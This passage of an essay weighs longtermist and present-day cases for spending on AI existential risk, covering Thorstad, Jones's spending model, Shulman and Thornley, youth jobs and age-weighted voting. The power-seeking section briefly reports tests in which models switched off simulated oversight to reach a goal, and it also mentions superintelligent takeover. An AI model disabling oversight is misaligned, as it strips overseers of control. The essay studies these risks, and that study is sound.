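Some people expect the danger to end because humanity will grow wiser or settle other planets. Thorstad finds the appeal to wisdom too vague. Settling other planets might help with asteroids, but he doubts that a superintelligence able to take over the Earth would struggle with a few colonists on Mars.

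Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Thorstad considers this economic argument one of the best, but objects that the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that countries tend to leave others to pay for protecting the world.

Thorstad leaves open whether AI itself could end the danger. If it did so within this century, then under his formula cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would be worth 20v if the risk in each later century were 0.1%, and 200v if it were 0.01%. Superintelligence is probably the best candidate anyone has suggested for ending the danger. Much of the AI risk that researchers describe comes from building the first superintelligence, so it may not return every century. If the first one were built safely, it might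 also stop wars, pandemics and the release of dangerous AI systems.

But cutting the risk from 20% to 0.01% a century means making the world 2,000 times safer and keeping it that way for about a million years. Several rival superintelligences might fight one another rather than keep the world safe. A single one powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could also enforce a dictator's rules forever, so safety from extinction could preserve a terrible future as reliably as a good one.

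Even a small chance that superintelligence would make humanity safe can make the one-tenth cut much more valuable. A 1% chance that it would reduce the later risk to 0.01% is enough to make the cut worth 2v, about 20 times as much as if the danger never ended. The economist Martin Weitzman made a similar point about discount rates. If rates of 1% and 5% are equally likely to be right, the average weight of a benefit in 200 years is about 7%, compared with 0.3% at the average rate of 3%, because the lower rate dominates the average over long periods.

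(Another economist, Christian Gollier, got the opposite result for discount rates by comparing values at the later date. But for survival, averaging is clearly right, since it simply gives the overall chance that anybody is alive.)

For the value to be astronomical, later centuries would have to be even safer than this. For the one-tenth cut to be worth a million centuries, the later risk would have to be about one in 50 million per century. Hardly anyone could be confident of that, so the argument again relies on small chances of enormous benefits.

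### Does fear of extinction make people impatient?

Growiec and Prettner also find that a higher risk makes the future count for less, but they study how patient people are rather than how patient they should be. In their model, people are impatient only because each person has a yearly chance m of dying and humanity has a yearly chance M of going extinct.

Someone who cares only about herself gives next year's benefits a weight of (1 − m)(1 − M), because she will enjoy them only if both she and humanity survive. If she cares just as much about her descendants, the weight is 1 − M, provided that births in the family keep up with deaths, because her descendants can enjoy the benefits if she dies but not if everyone does.

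Suppose m is 1% a year, and people who thought the risk of extinction was 0.1% a year come to believe that it is 1%. These are the weights they give to a benefit 30 years away:

| Whom the person cares about | Extinction risk 0.1% a year | Extinction risk 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only herself | 72% | 55% |
| Her whole family line | 97% | 74% |

Both become less patient, and the woman who cares about her family loses the extra patience she had because of her descendants. Taking the danger seriously can therefore make people less willing to pay to prevent it, which is the paradox in Growiec and Prettner's title.

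The effect is probably small in practice. If people already discount the future by 33% a year, as in the experiments, or by the 5% common in economic models, another percentage point changes little. Growiec and Prettner also allow an important exception, which is that people who believe a measure will work can support it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time.

That exception covers most of what campaigners on AI risk ask for. In the model, halving a risk of 1% a year extends humanity's average remaining time from about 100 years to 200, a large gain for anyone who cares about her descendants. The paradox better explains why frightened people might neglect pensions or railways than why they would reject a treaty they expected to save them. It also suggests that warning people without offering a remedy could backfire.

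### What if the risk from AI is smaller?

Longtermists often name AI as the largest source of existential risk this century, so doubts about that risk affect their whole case. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), Thorstad challenges one of the main arguments for the risk. According to that argument, power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will try to take it from humans.

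Thorstad agrees that power is useful for most goals but denies that this is enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. One would also have to show that AI wouldn't care enough about the harm to refrain from causing it. He thinks neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking show this.

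As evidence that AI models understand such limits, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But what a model says is weak evidence of what it would do with real power, and in the tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, models switched off simulated oversight to reach a goal. Thorstad's argument is stronger as a criticism of one argument that AI is dangerous than as a reason to think AI is safe.

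He thinks that, if he is right, causes such as poverty, global health and climate change may become relatively more attractive. How much more depends on how many people are still to come. If the number is 10¹⁴, the risk from AI would have to be 4,000 times lower than Greaves and MacAskill's cautious 0.1% for bednets to do as much good per dollar as work on AI risk. If it is 15 billion, bednets do more good per dollar even at 0.1%.

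In Thorstad's constant-risk model, the value of reducing AI risk depends on AI's share of total extinction risk. Halving the risk from AI this century is worth 25 years of human life if AI accounts for half of the total, but only 2.5 years if it accounts for a twentieth.

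## Do the interests of people alive today already justify urgent action?

Someone who gives no weight to future generations could still want governments to spend heavily on AI safety, because an AI catastrophe would kill people alive today. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates how much spending their lives alone would justify.

At the usual American value of $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000. But the money would protect the rest of people's lives, and they could spread the cost over the ten or twenty years before the danger arrives, paying between 5% and 10% of their income each year.

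People should pay that much only if it removed the whole risk. Jones therefore adds a factor for how well the money works:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01. He measures the value of a life in years of average consumption. At $56,000 a year, a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years. With a 1% risk, s is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or about 1.8% of GDP.

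Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it, mostly by staying at home, though he admits that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

In his full model, money works less well the more people spend. The baseline is a 1% risk that arrives in ten years. Money can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. These are some of the results:

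| Assumptions | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| A future population the size of today's also counts | 29.5% |

In the last row, Jones treats each future life as worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, because a newborn has about twice as long to live.

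Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, including a risk from 0% to 2%. The optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations, typically because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones settled on at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

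A risk of 1% is well below most published estimates, though the middle 90% of answers from AI researchers in the 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Growiec and Prettner built a separate model in *The Economics of p(doom)* and also concluded that a rational person would spend huge sums on safety and, in some cases, would prefer that nobody developed transformative AI.

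### Counting all ten years of spending

Jones's largest spending figures are inconsistent with his own estimate of the benefits. He calculates that removing all of the avoidable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years removes only two-thirds of that risk, which is worth about 40% of a year's GDP, and costs 158%, almost four times as much.

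This is probably because the model compares the benefits of ten years of spending with the cost of one year. In the baseline, the first dollar appears to prevent about $4.20 worth of deaths. If all ten years of costs count, that falls to 42 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero.

The correction is a factor of ten, so Jones's baseline answer of 15.8% would be right for a risk of 10% rather than 1%. It would still be right for Hinton, whose range starts at 10%. The risk in the simulations was never above 2%, so most of them would probably come out at zero.

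A simpler test of Jones's 1% proposal avoids this problem. Spending 1% of American GDP for ten years costs about $3.1 trillion. At $10 million a life, the spending has to save 310,000 Americans on average to be worth the cost, which means reducing each American's risk of death by about 0.09 percentage points. That is about a tenth of the risk from AI if that risk is 1%, and about a hundredth if it is 10%.

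### How the answer changes with age

The typical person in Jones's model is 40 and has 40 years left, of which 30 will remain when the danger arrives. Jones reduces the value of their life in proportion, from $10 million to $7.5 million. He doesn't consider other ages, but the same scaling gives the figures below. They apply to a 1% risk if we count costs as Jones does, and to a 10% risk if we count all ten years of costs.

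| Age | Years left now | Years left when the danger arrives | Benefit from the first dollar | Best share of GDP to spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 50 | $7.10 | 21% |
| 40 | 40 | 30 | $4.20 | 16% |
| 50 | 32 | 22 | $3.10 | 12% |
| 60 | 24 | 14 | $2.00 | 8% |
| 70 | 15 | 5 | $0.70 | None |

In Jones's model, the best choice is to spend nothing if the first dollar prevents less than a dollar's worth of deaths, because each later dollar prevents even less. This applies to a 70-year-old who cares only about herself, since she has five years at stake and would need about seven to justify any spending.

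She is close to the threshold, though. Subtracting ten years from her life expectancy slightly understates her stake. People who reach 80 live another 9.4 years on average, so after allowing for the chance that she dies before then, she has about seven years at stake. A higher risk would also change the answer. If all ten years of costs count and the risk is 20%, even five years at stake would justify spending about 4% of GDP.

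The table probably overstates how much of their own money young people would pay. Aldy and Viscusi's results suggest that a 20-year-old has the most to gain from the spending but may be the least able to afford it.

Even slight concern for younger relatives can change the 70-year-old's answer. Suppose she has a 20-year-old grandson who will have 50 years left when the danger arrives. If she values a year of his life at just over 4% of a year of hers, she reaches the seven-year threshold. If she values it at half a year of hers, she has 30 years at stake, the same as Jones's 40-year-old, and should also want to spend 16% of GDP.

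A 70-year-old without a family could reach the threshold by giving one person not yet born about 3% of the weight she gives herself. So the zero in the table applies only to the few people who care almost nothing about anyone younger.

### What would the money buy?

All these estimates depend on a guess about how much spending would reduce the risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, points out that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. If some of them are right, part of the spending would increase the risk.

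In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari calls the paper "admirably bold" but questions the comparison with Covid. The danger from AI is more speculative than Covid, which clearly killed individual people, and it's less clear what anyone would be paying for, whereas economists could measure what lockdowns cost. Lashkari also suggests comparing AI to climate change, whose effects are more predictable, yet the United States spends only about 0.6% to 1.2% on preventing or limiting them.

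He also doubts that spending on safety is separate from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect development too. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, goes further, saying the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically. If so, the main downside of reducing the risk would be delayed benefits, including the medical ones on which Bostrom bases his case for speed, and a research budget wouldn't account for that delay.

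Gans probably overstates the point. Money can pay for tests of dangerous abilities, better computer security and research into how models work, all without a long delay. But it is hard to see how anyone could usefully spend $310 billion a year on this work soon, because too few people are trained to do it.

Lashkari and Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, both ask whether human extinction is just the sum of everyone's deaths, as Jones assumes. Chevalier looks at what governments have paid to prevent it. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion on learning to find and deflect asteroids, which reduced the chance of an impact wiping out Americans over ten years by about 12 in a million. That is roughly $750,000 for each life saved, a tenth of the figure Jones uses.

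The low figure doesn't show that Americans think extinction matters less than ordinary deaths. In a 2023 poll that Chevalier cites, only 9% said NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that people put little pressure on politicians to spend more because they find very small risks hard to judge. AI risk is even harder to judge because nobody can measure it.

She also expects each country to leave others to pay for AI safety. A country that pays to make AI safer gets only part of the benefit, and if it slows its own companies, others may speed up. Jones told Gilson that AI companies face the same problem, since each may feel safer continuing to compete whatever the others do. He suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, and international agreements like those on nuclear weapons.

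### An ordinary test for government spending

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a conclusion similar to Jones's with smaller sums of money. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people, and borrow Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. Since at least five in nine people would die, each American has about a 1% chance of being killed in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

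The AI figure may be too high for this purpose. Ord's 10% covers any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, which could include a loss of power that leaves most people alive. On the other hand, Shulman and Thornley spread the risk evenly over the century, and many researchers now expect the worst of the danger to come much sooner.

They propose a set of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and test it with cost-benefit analysis, the method American agencies already use for safety rules. They deliberately choose cautious figures:

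1. The measures reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average.
2. At $7 million a life, the low end of the range the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting the benefit at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the years saved belong to Americans who are already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion.

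So the measures pass a cost-benefit test even if it counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. Also using a standard value of life and a 3% discount rate would raise that to more than 20 times.

Very little of this money is for AI, however. Most would pay for vaccines, protective equipment and a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens. Research on AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion. The whole package could therefore be justified even if the AI part were not, but the AI part is easy to justify because it costs so little. On the same cautious figures, it would have to prevent only about one AI catastrophe in 700.

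### Why longtermism "overshoots"

Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving out the far future. They think strong longtermism "overshoots", because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk as well as more spending on safety. A government that acted on it might raise taxes steeply, cut pensions and medical care, and pay scientists large salaries to stay away from risky research. It might also build underground colonies whose residents would stay there permanently and train to restart civilization.

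Most voters would reject such a government, so Shulman and Thornley call the policy democratically unacceptable. Cost-benefit analysis is much less likely to require more than people will accept, because it is based on what they would pay to protect themselves. But its recommendations are not necessarily popular. Voters who favour safety rules still rank AI far below everyday problems, and Shulman and Thornley admit that politicians have little to gain from acting.

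They also argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as a longtermist policy would, because the best measures are justified under both and measures tend to make one another less useful. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilization, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point of risk, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point.

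This reasoning is more convincing for pandemics than for AI. Once a government has paid for the best research, the main way left to reduce AI risk may be to delay superintelligence, and the two tests can support very different delays. People alive today might want to wait months or years, whereas a longtermist might want to wait centuries.

Shulman and Thornley give longtermism a modest role in funding measures that would help humanity recover from a catastrophe but do little for people alive now, such as a refuge for a few thousand survivors. They think longtermists should try to persuade citizens to pay for these measures voluntarily, and governments should then spend what citizens are willing to give. Contributions averaging $5 a year per American would raise $1.65 billion, which Shulman and Thornley consider enough for extensive refuges.

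They want longtermists to promise not to push governments to go beyond this, even in private. Without that promise, others may suspect that longtermists would sacrifice them for the future if given the chance, and refuse to cooperate at all. The promise would also protect longtermists' influence, but it would commit them to a policy that many of them must think far too weak.

### Cheaper lives to save

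A common objection to Jones is that $10 million is a huge amount to pay to save a life when bednets save one for about $4,000. Someone who wants to save as many living people as possible should compare AI safety with bednets, not with American road safety.

The answer depends on how much of the risk a billion dollars would remove, and published guesses differ by a factor of about 900. This table shows what each guess implies if an AI catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people alive. Shulman and Thornley's guesses were for their whole package, so the table assumes that money spent on reducing AI risk would work as well as money spent on the package.

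| Guess | Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | Cost per life if the risk is 1% | Cost per life if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline | 1 in 90,000 | $1.1 million | $110,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 1 in 7,400 | $90,000 | $9,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, more realistic | 1 in 1,500 | $18,000 | $1,800 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 1 in 100 | $1,200 | $120 |

Bednets save more lives for the money than AI safety work in five of the eight cases. The evidence for bednets is also far better, because researchers have counted the children who survived, while all the figures for AI safety are guesses. A donor who cares only about people alive today has good reason to choose bednets unless they think the risk from AI is high and their money would go to an unusually good safety project.

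The comparison is less of a problem for Jones, and for Shulman and Thornley, because they ask what a government should do for its own citizens. The United States already spends millions of dollars to save one American life. If it will spend that much to prevent a road death, it should be willing to spend as much to prevent a death from AI. One can fairly object that rich countries should spend more on saving lives abroad, but that objection applies to most of their spending, not only to spending on AI risk.

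Counting everyone in the world also makes a strong case for countries to share the cost of AI safety. Even on Jones's pessimistic guess, if the risk is 1%, each life saved would cost $1.1 million, well below what many rich countries pay to save one of their own citizens. If Americans acted alone and counted only themselves, the same guess would put the cost at about $26 million a life.

### Young people's jobs

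Some critics think that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. A 2023 Nature editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The fast.ai article that rejected extinction as a global priority argued that focusing on it could make more likely dangers worse. It said that the rules AI companies were requesting against rogue AI would strengthen those companies' position, and that the greatest risks from technology have usually come from the people who control it.

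For young people, the most obvious present harm is to their job prospects. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment fell by 16% in relative terms, after allowing for firm-wide problems. More experienced workers kept their jobs. The losses were greatest where AI did people's work for them instead of helping them do it.

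Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same effect in unemployment figures for the summer of 2026, when many people expected a disaster. Unemployment among recent graduates was not unusually high for a summer, and had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or with young people who hadn't been to college. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant rise.

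*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that companies in France have hired fewer young people on permanent contracts since the end of 2022, especially in jobs that AI can do or assist. But fewer contracts have also ended, and companies that use AI intensively employ about as many people overall as other companies.

These findings can all be true. Young people who can't get a job in software may take one elsewhere, which would reduce employment in exposed jobs without raising unemployment. They could still be worse off, but the unemployment rate would not show it, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and works in a shop counts as employed.

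A rough calculation suggests a 1% risk of death would still outweigh these job losses. If each of the missing 16% lost a full year's average consumption of $56,000, the loss would average about $9,000 a year for each young worker in these jobs. A 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 by Jones's standard, so the job losses would have to last about 11 years to match it. But the job losses come from payroll records, while the 1% is a forecast that sceptics reject. The calculation also leaves out how the job losses affect people's confidence and later careers.

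### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI threatening humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a comparison group read nothing. The items were real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

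Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. But they also rated those harms as slightly more likely, and neither effect appeared in the third and largest experiment.

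In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than an existential catastrophe. So the experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers stop caring about bias or jobs.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a minister who spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on young people's jobs. The paper also cites research arguing that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

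Distraction could also work the other way. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They say that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people campaigning about extinction may gain more by joining the argument about jobs than by competing with it.

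### Which policies need the far future?

Many policies make sense for people alive today as well as for later generations, but some depend almost entirely on the far future:

| Policy | For people alive today | For the far future |
|---|---|---|
| Research on AI safety, and testing of new models | Worth billions of dollars if it removes even a small part of the risk | Worth far more |
| Defences against pandemics | Worth it even to prevent another Covid | Worth it |
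| A pause of a few months before releasing superintelligence | Worth it for most people if safety improves quickly | Worth it |
| Help for young people who lose work to AI | Worth it if the schemes work | Makes little difference |
| Refuges for a few thousand survivors | Saves almost nobody | Worth it |
| A delay of 70 years to remove a small risk | Bad for nearly everyone, if AI would extend their lives | Worth it |

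The pandemic measures don't depend on any forecast of an unprecedented disaster. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so Shulman and Thornley calculate that lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would justify spending up to $32 billion a year. Such pandemics happen about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent only one in five.

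Safety research has no such track record, so the case for it depends on how much a government spends. The first few billion dollars could be worth spending if the risk from AI is 1%. A programme on the scale of Jones's $310 billion a year would be justified only if the risk were nearer 10%, there were better evidence that spending reduces it, or several countries shared the cost.

The interests of people alive today and those of people not yet born diverge when delays are long. If the risk is high and falls steadily, a 20-year-old might want to wait 20 years for her own sake. Once the risk has fallen to 1%, waiting another decade would spare her at most a 1% chance of death, while her chance of dying from something else in that decade would be about 1% or higher. The case for waiting longer then has to rest on the interests of people who haven't been born.

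## Should the young and the unborn have more political say?

Children and people not yet born can't vote on how long to wait for superintelligence. Yet many philosophers accept the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?* argues that anyone who accepts this principle also has reason to accept a weighted version, in which the people with most at stake get the most say. A law that lasts fifty years will govern most of a twenty-year-old's remaining life but only about nine years of an eighty-year-old's, so on this view the twenty-year-old should have more votes.

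In practice, older people have more political influence. About three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over voted in the 2024 presidential election, compared with roughly half of those aged 18 to 24. When the current Congress began in January 2025, the median senator was about 65 and the median House member was in their late fifties. The University of Bath paper *An egalitarian answer to gerontocracy* argues that the turnout gap gives politicians a reason to put older people's preferences first, and that this has contributed to inequality and slow economic growth.

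The gap matters only if people of different ages want different things, and that depends on the subject. *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice* (Van Parijs, 1998) cites a 1982 survey in which 80% of Belgians over 65 wanted higher pensions, compared with 61% of those under 25. Only 31% of the oldest group wanted higher child benefits. But American surveys found about equal support for public pensions at every age, perhaps because young people expect to grow old.

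### Shifting votes towards the young

The simplest reform is to let people vote at 16. Brazil and Nicaragua already allowed this when Van Parijs was writing, and Austria, where the minimum age was then 19, lowered it to 16 in 2007. Opponents say that 16-year-olds depend on their parents and don't understand enough about politics. Supporters answer that the same is true of many adults who vote.

Lowering the voting age would rarely change an election result. A two-year reduction would add about 3% to the American electorate. If the new voters turned out at the same rate as everyone else and split 70 to 30, they would change the winner only where the margin was below about 1.3 percentage points.

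Parents could cast votes on behalf of their younger children, which would have enlarged the American electorate in 2000 by about a third. France came close to this in 1923, when the National Assembly agreed by 440 votes to 135 to consider it together with votes for women. The government stalled, and an election and a financial crisis then pushed both ideas off the agenda.

Parents who cast votes for their children might vote in their own interests instead. Van Parijs also worries that large families could use their extra votes to make childless people pay for them. Stephanopoulos (2025) would rather have young adults cast the children's votes, because surveys show that the two groups' political views typically differ by only a few percentage points. That would represent children's opinions well, but a four-year-old should be protected from an AI catastrophe whatever her opinions are, and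 her parents probably care more about her survival than a student she has never met does.

In *Age-Weighted Voting*, William MacAskill suggests giving everyone votes roughly in proportion to their remaining life expectancy. People aged 18 to 27 would have six votes each, and the number would fall by one every ten years until it reached one at 68. This would lower the age of the median American voter only from 55 to 40. MacAskill thought the idea needed much more investigation before he would endorse it. One critic replied that anyone who wants 40-year-olds to decide should simply give them more votes. The critic also expected politicians to respond to the weights by promising to cancel student debt.

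Van Parijs considered a similar scheme, with an extra vote for every 25 years a person can expect to live, but found it troubling because groups with longer life expectancies would get more votes. American women would keep their third vote until 30 and men only until 24. Black men, who at the time could expect to live less than 50 more years at age 18, would never have a third vote. His solution was to reduce everyone's votes at the same ages, whatever their group's life expectancy.

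The bluntest proposal came from Douglas Stewart, a professor who wanted Americans to lose the vote at 70 or when they retired, whichever came first. He wrote in 1970 that the old were "dangerously free from the consequences" of their political acts. Van Parijs thought other ways to limit older people's power were more promising, such as fining only the young for not voting, or requiring long-term laws to win a majority among representatives elected by younger voters.

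But having little to lose can also make people more impartial. MacAskill mentions the extreme case of someone voting on their deathbed, who has only moral reasons to guide them. In a 1990 Swiss referendum on abandoning nuclear power, support was 64% among voters under 30, 32% among those in their fifties and 46% among those over 60. We can't tell from one vote why support was higher among the over-60s than among those in their fifties, but they might have cared less about electricity bills and more about radioactive waste.

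### What extra votes would do to AI policy

Worry about AI also dips among people aged 50 to 64, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*. MacAskill did not apply his weights to opinions about AI, but a rough calculation is easy to make. This table combines them with the June 2026 figures and the approximate age mix of American adults, assuming that everyone votes:

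| Age | More concerned than excited about AI | Share of votes now | Share of votes with MacAskill's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 20% | 34% |
| 30–49 | 51% | 33% | 41% |
| 50–64 | 47% | 24% | 18% |
| 65 and over | 59% | 23% | 8% |

The weights cut the oldest group's share of the vote by about two-thirds, but the national figure falls only from 52.7% to 52.3%. Taking the vote away from everyone over 65, the harshest measure against older voters, would lower it to 50.8%, making the electorate slightly less worried about AI.

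Weighting votes by age changes policy only where age groups disagree. In Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, 71% of voters under 25 voted to remain and 64% of those over 65 voted to leave. The Week's *When should a young person's vote count for more* (2024) cites a calculation that weighting votes by age would have reversed the result. It also warns against adjusting the weights to get the outcome one wants.

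The date of a superintelligence launch could divide voters by age in the same way, if they voted only for their own survival. Suppose the risk is 20% now and falls by a tenth each year. A 55-year-old would then want to wait about seven years and a 40-year-old about thirteen, so lowering the median voter's age from 55 to 40 would nearly double the delay. Even thirteen years is far less than the centuries a longtermist might want. Young voters are only a partial substitute for people who don't yet exist, as MacAskill recognizes when he asks whether looking twenty years further ahead helps much with the very long term.

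Young people might also use their extra votes on issues other than AI risk. In Axios' summer 2026 *Youth poll* of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, 96% were concerned about the cost of rent, groceries, petrol or utilities, and 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier. A politician trying to win these voters would probably focus on living costs first.

### Equal votes and equal lives

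Most democracies give citizens equal votes even when they have unequal stakes. Soldiers don't get extra votes on war, or patients on hospitals. *Too old to vote?* concludes that a right to equal influence over elections can't justify taking the vote away from older people entirely. It also finds that weighting votes to reduce their influence would hardly ever be applicable or work reliably in different political circumstances.

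The usual reply is that age differs from sex or race because everyone passes through every age. An article in the Canadian magazine Policy Options argues that a rule against the elderly eventually affects everyone equally, so it isn't discriminatory if the government introduces it properly. Under MacAskill's scale, each person would have more votes when young and fewer when old, and people who lived equally long would have had the same total.

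Not everyone passes through every age. Valente (2023) points out that we can help people who will die young only while they are young. This favours MacAskill's scale. Someone who dies on their 38th birthday has had 32% as many voting years as someone who dies on their 80th, but with the weights they would have had 52% as much lifetime voting power.

People who are already old are a harder problem. A woman who is 70 when the scheme begins had an ordinary vote at 20, not six, and would now have less than a third of an average vote for the rest of her life. MacAskill suggests passing the law now but starting it twenty years later, which would be fairer but too late for a danger that may arrive in ten. Even a person who had six votes when she was young might not feel that they make up for having so little say at 75, since they can't help her if a government then cuts her pension.

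Reformers also face a dilemma, which Van Parijs takes from the sociologist Claus Offe. If most voters already want the policies a reform is meant to produce, they don't need the reform, and if they don't want those policies, they won't vote for it. Van Parijs answers that today's majority may want to protect a policy from future electorates, and that people may support the same reform for different reasons. On AI, though, most Americans of every age already support more caution, so a government could act without changing anyone's voting rights.

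### Can equal votes protect the future?

In 2014 Oliver Hauser, David Rand and two colleagues tested whether people would leave something for strangers who came after them. They gave groups of five online players a pool of 100 units, from which each player could take up to 20, according to Harvard Gazette's *Tomorrow isn’t such a long time* (2014). If the group took no more than half, the pool refilled for another group recruited later. If it took more, later groups got nothing.

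Players quickly exhausted the pool in nearly every game, typically because four were generous and one took the maximum. If four players take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60, so the four have given up money without helping anybody. Some players took a lot because they were afraid that others would.

The researchers then had each group vote on how much to take, and gave every player the median of the five votes. If four people vote for 10 and one votes for 20, everyone gets 10 and the pool survives. With this rule, nearly all the pools survived. Rand explained that an average would not have worked as well, because a player who expected someone else to vote for 20 might have to vote for zero to balance it. With the median, people can vote for what they want.

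The limit was exact in that game, but nobody knows exactly how much AI development is too much. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, ran a version in which the pool refilled if a group took 40 units or fewer. They told some groups this, and told others only that the limit was between 30 and 50. These are the shares of groups that left a full pool for the next one:

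| Rule | Players knew the limit | Players knew only the range |
|---|---|---|
| Each player decides alone | 16.7% | 23.1% |
| Everyone gets the median vote | 87.5% | 84.6% |

Voting worked partly by overruling greedy players, but it also changed what people chose. When Balmford and colleagues simulated groups that knew the limit, 19% of pools refilled without a vote. Applying the median rule to the same choices raised this to only 33%, but with real votes it was 90%. Most of the improvement came from people taking less once they knew everybody else would have to as well.

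These results are encouraging for ordinary democracy, since each player had one equal vote and nobody represented the later groups. But a player who took 8 units instead of 20 gave up only 60 cents, and giving up a cure for one's own cancer would be much harder.

In the 2014 experiment, voting also protected the pool only when the result bound every player. An election in one country doesn't bind AI developers in another, so Americans who voted to slow down could end up like the four generous players. Extra votes for young Americans wouldn't change that, but an international agreement might.

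### Speaking for people in 2060

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo developed Future Design, a method in which some people play the part of a future generation while a group makes a decision. *The impact of imaginary future generations* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test in which groups of three had ten minutes to choose between a selfish option and a sustainable one. Only 28% of ordinary groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 60% of groups in which one member represented future people.

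Kuo and colleagues found in a Taiwanese survey with 950 valid responses that imagining themselves as future people made respondents 11% more likely to choose a carbon tax over the country's existing scheme. But the method doesn't always work. In a study in Bangladesh, it had a clear effect in rural areas but little effect in cities, and in another study it didn't make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

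Imagining life in the future may also change what people approve of more than what they will pay. University of Osaka's *Adopting the perspective of Imaginary Future Generations* (2025) reports on a survey of 696 residents of the city of Suita, who answered questions about their water supply first as themselves and then as if they lived in 2050. They became more favourable to higher water rates, but the increase they would accept did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Since they had just read an explanation of the method, some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

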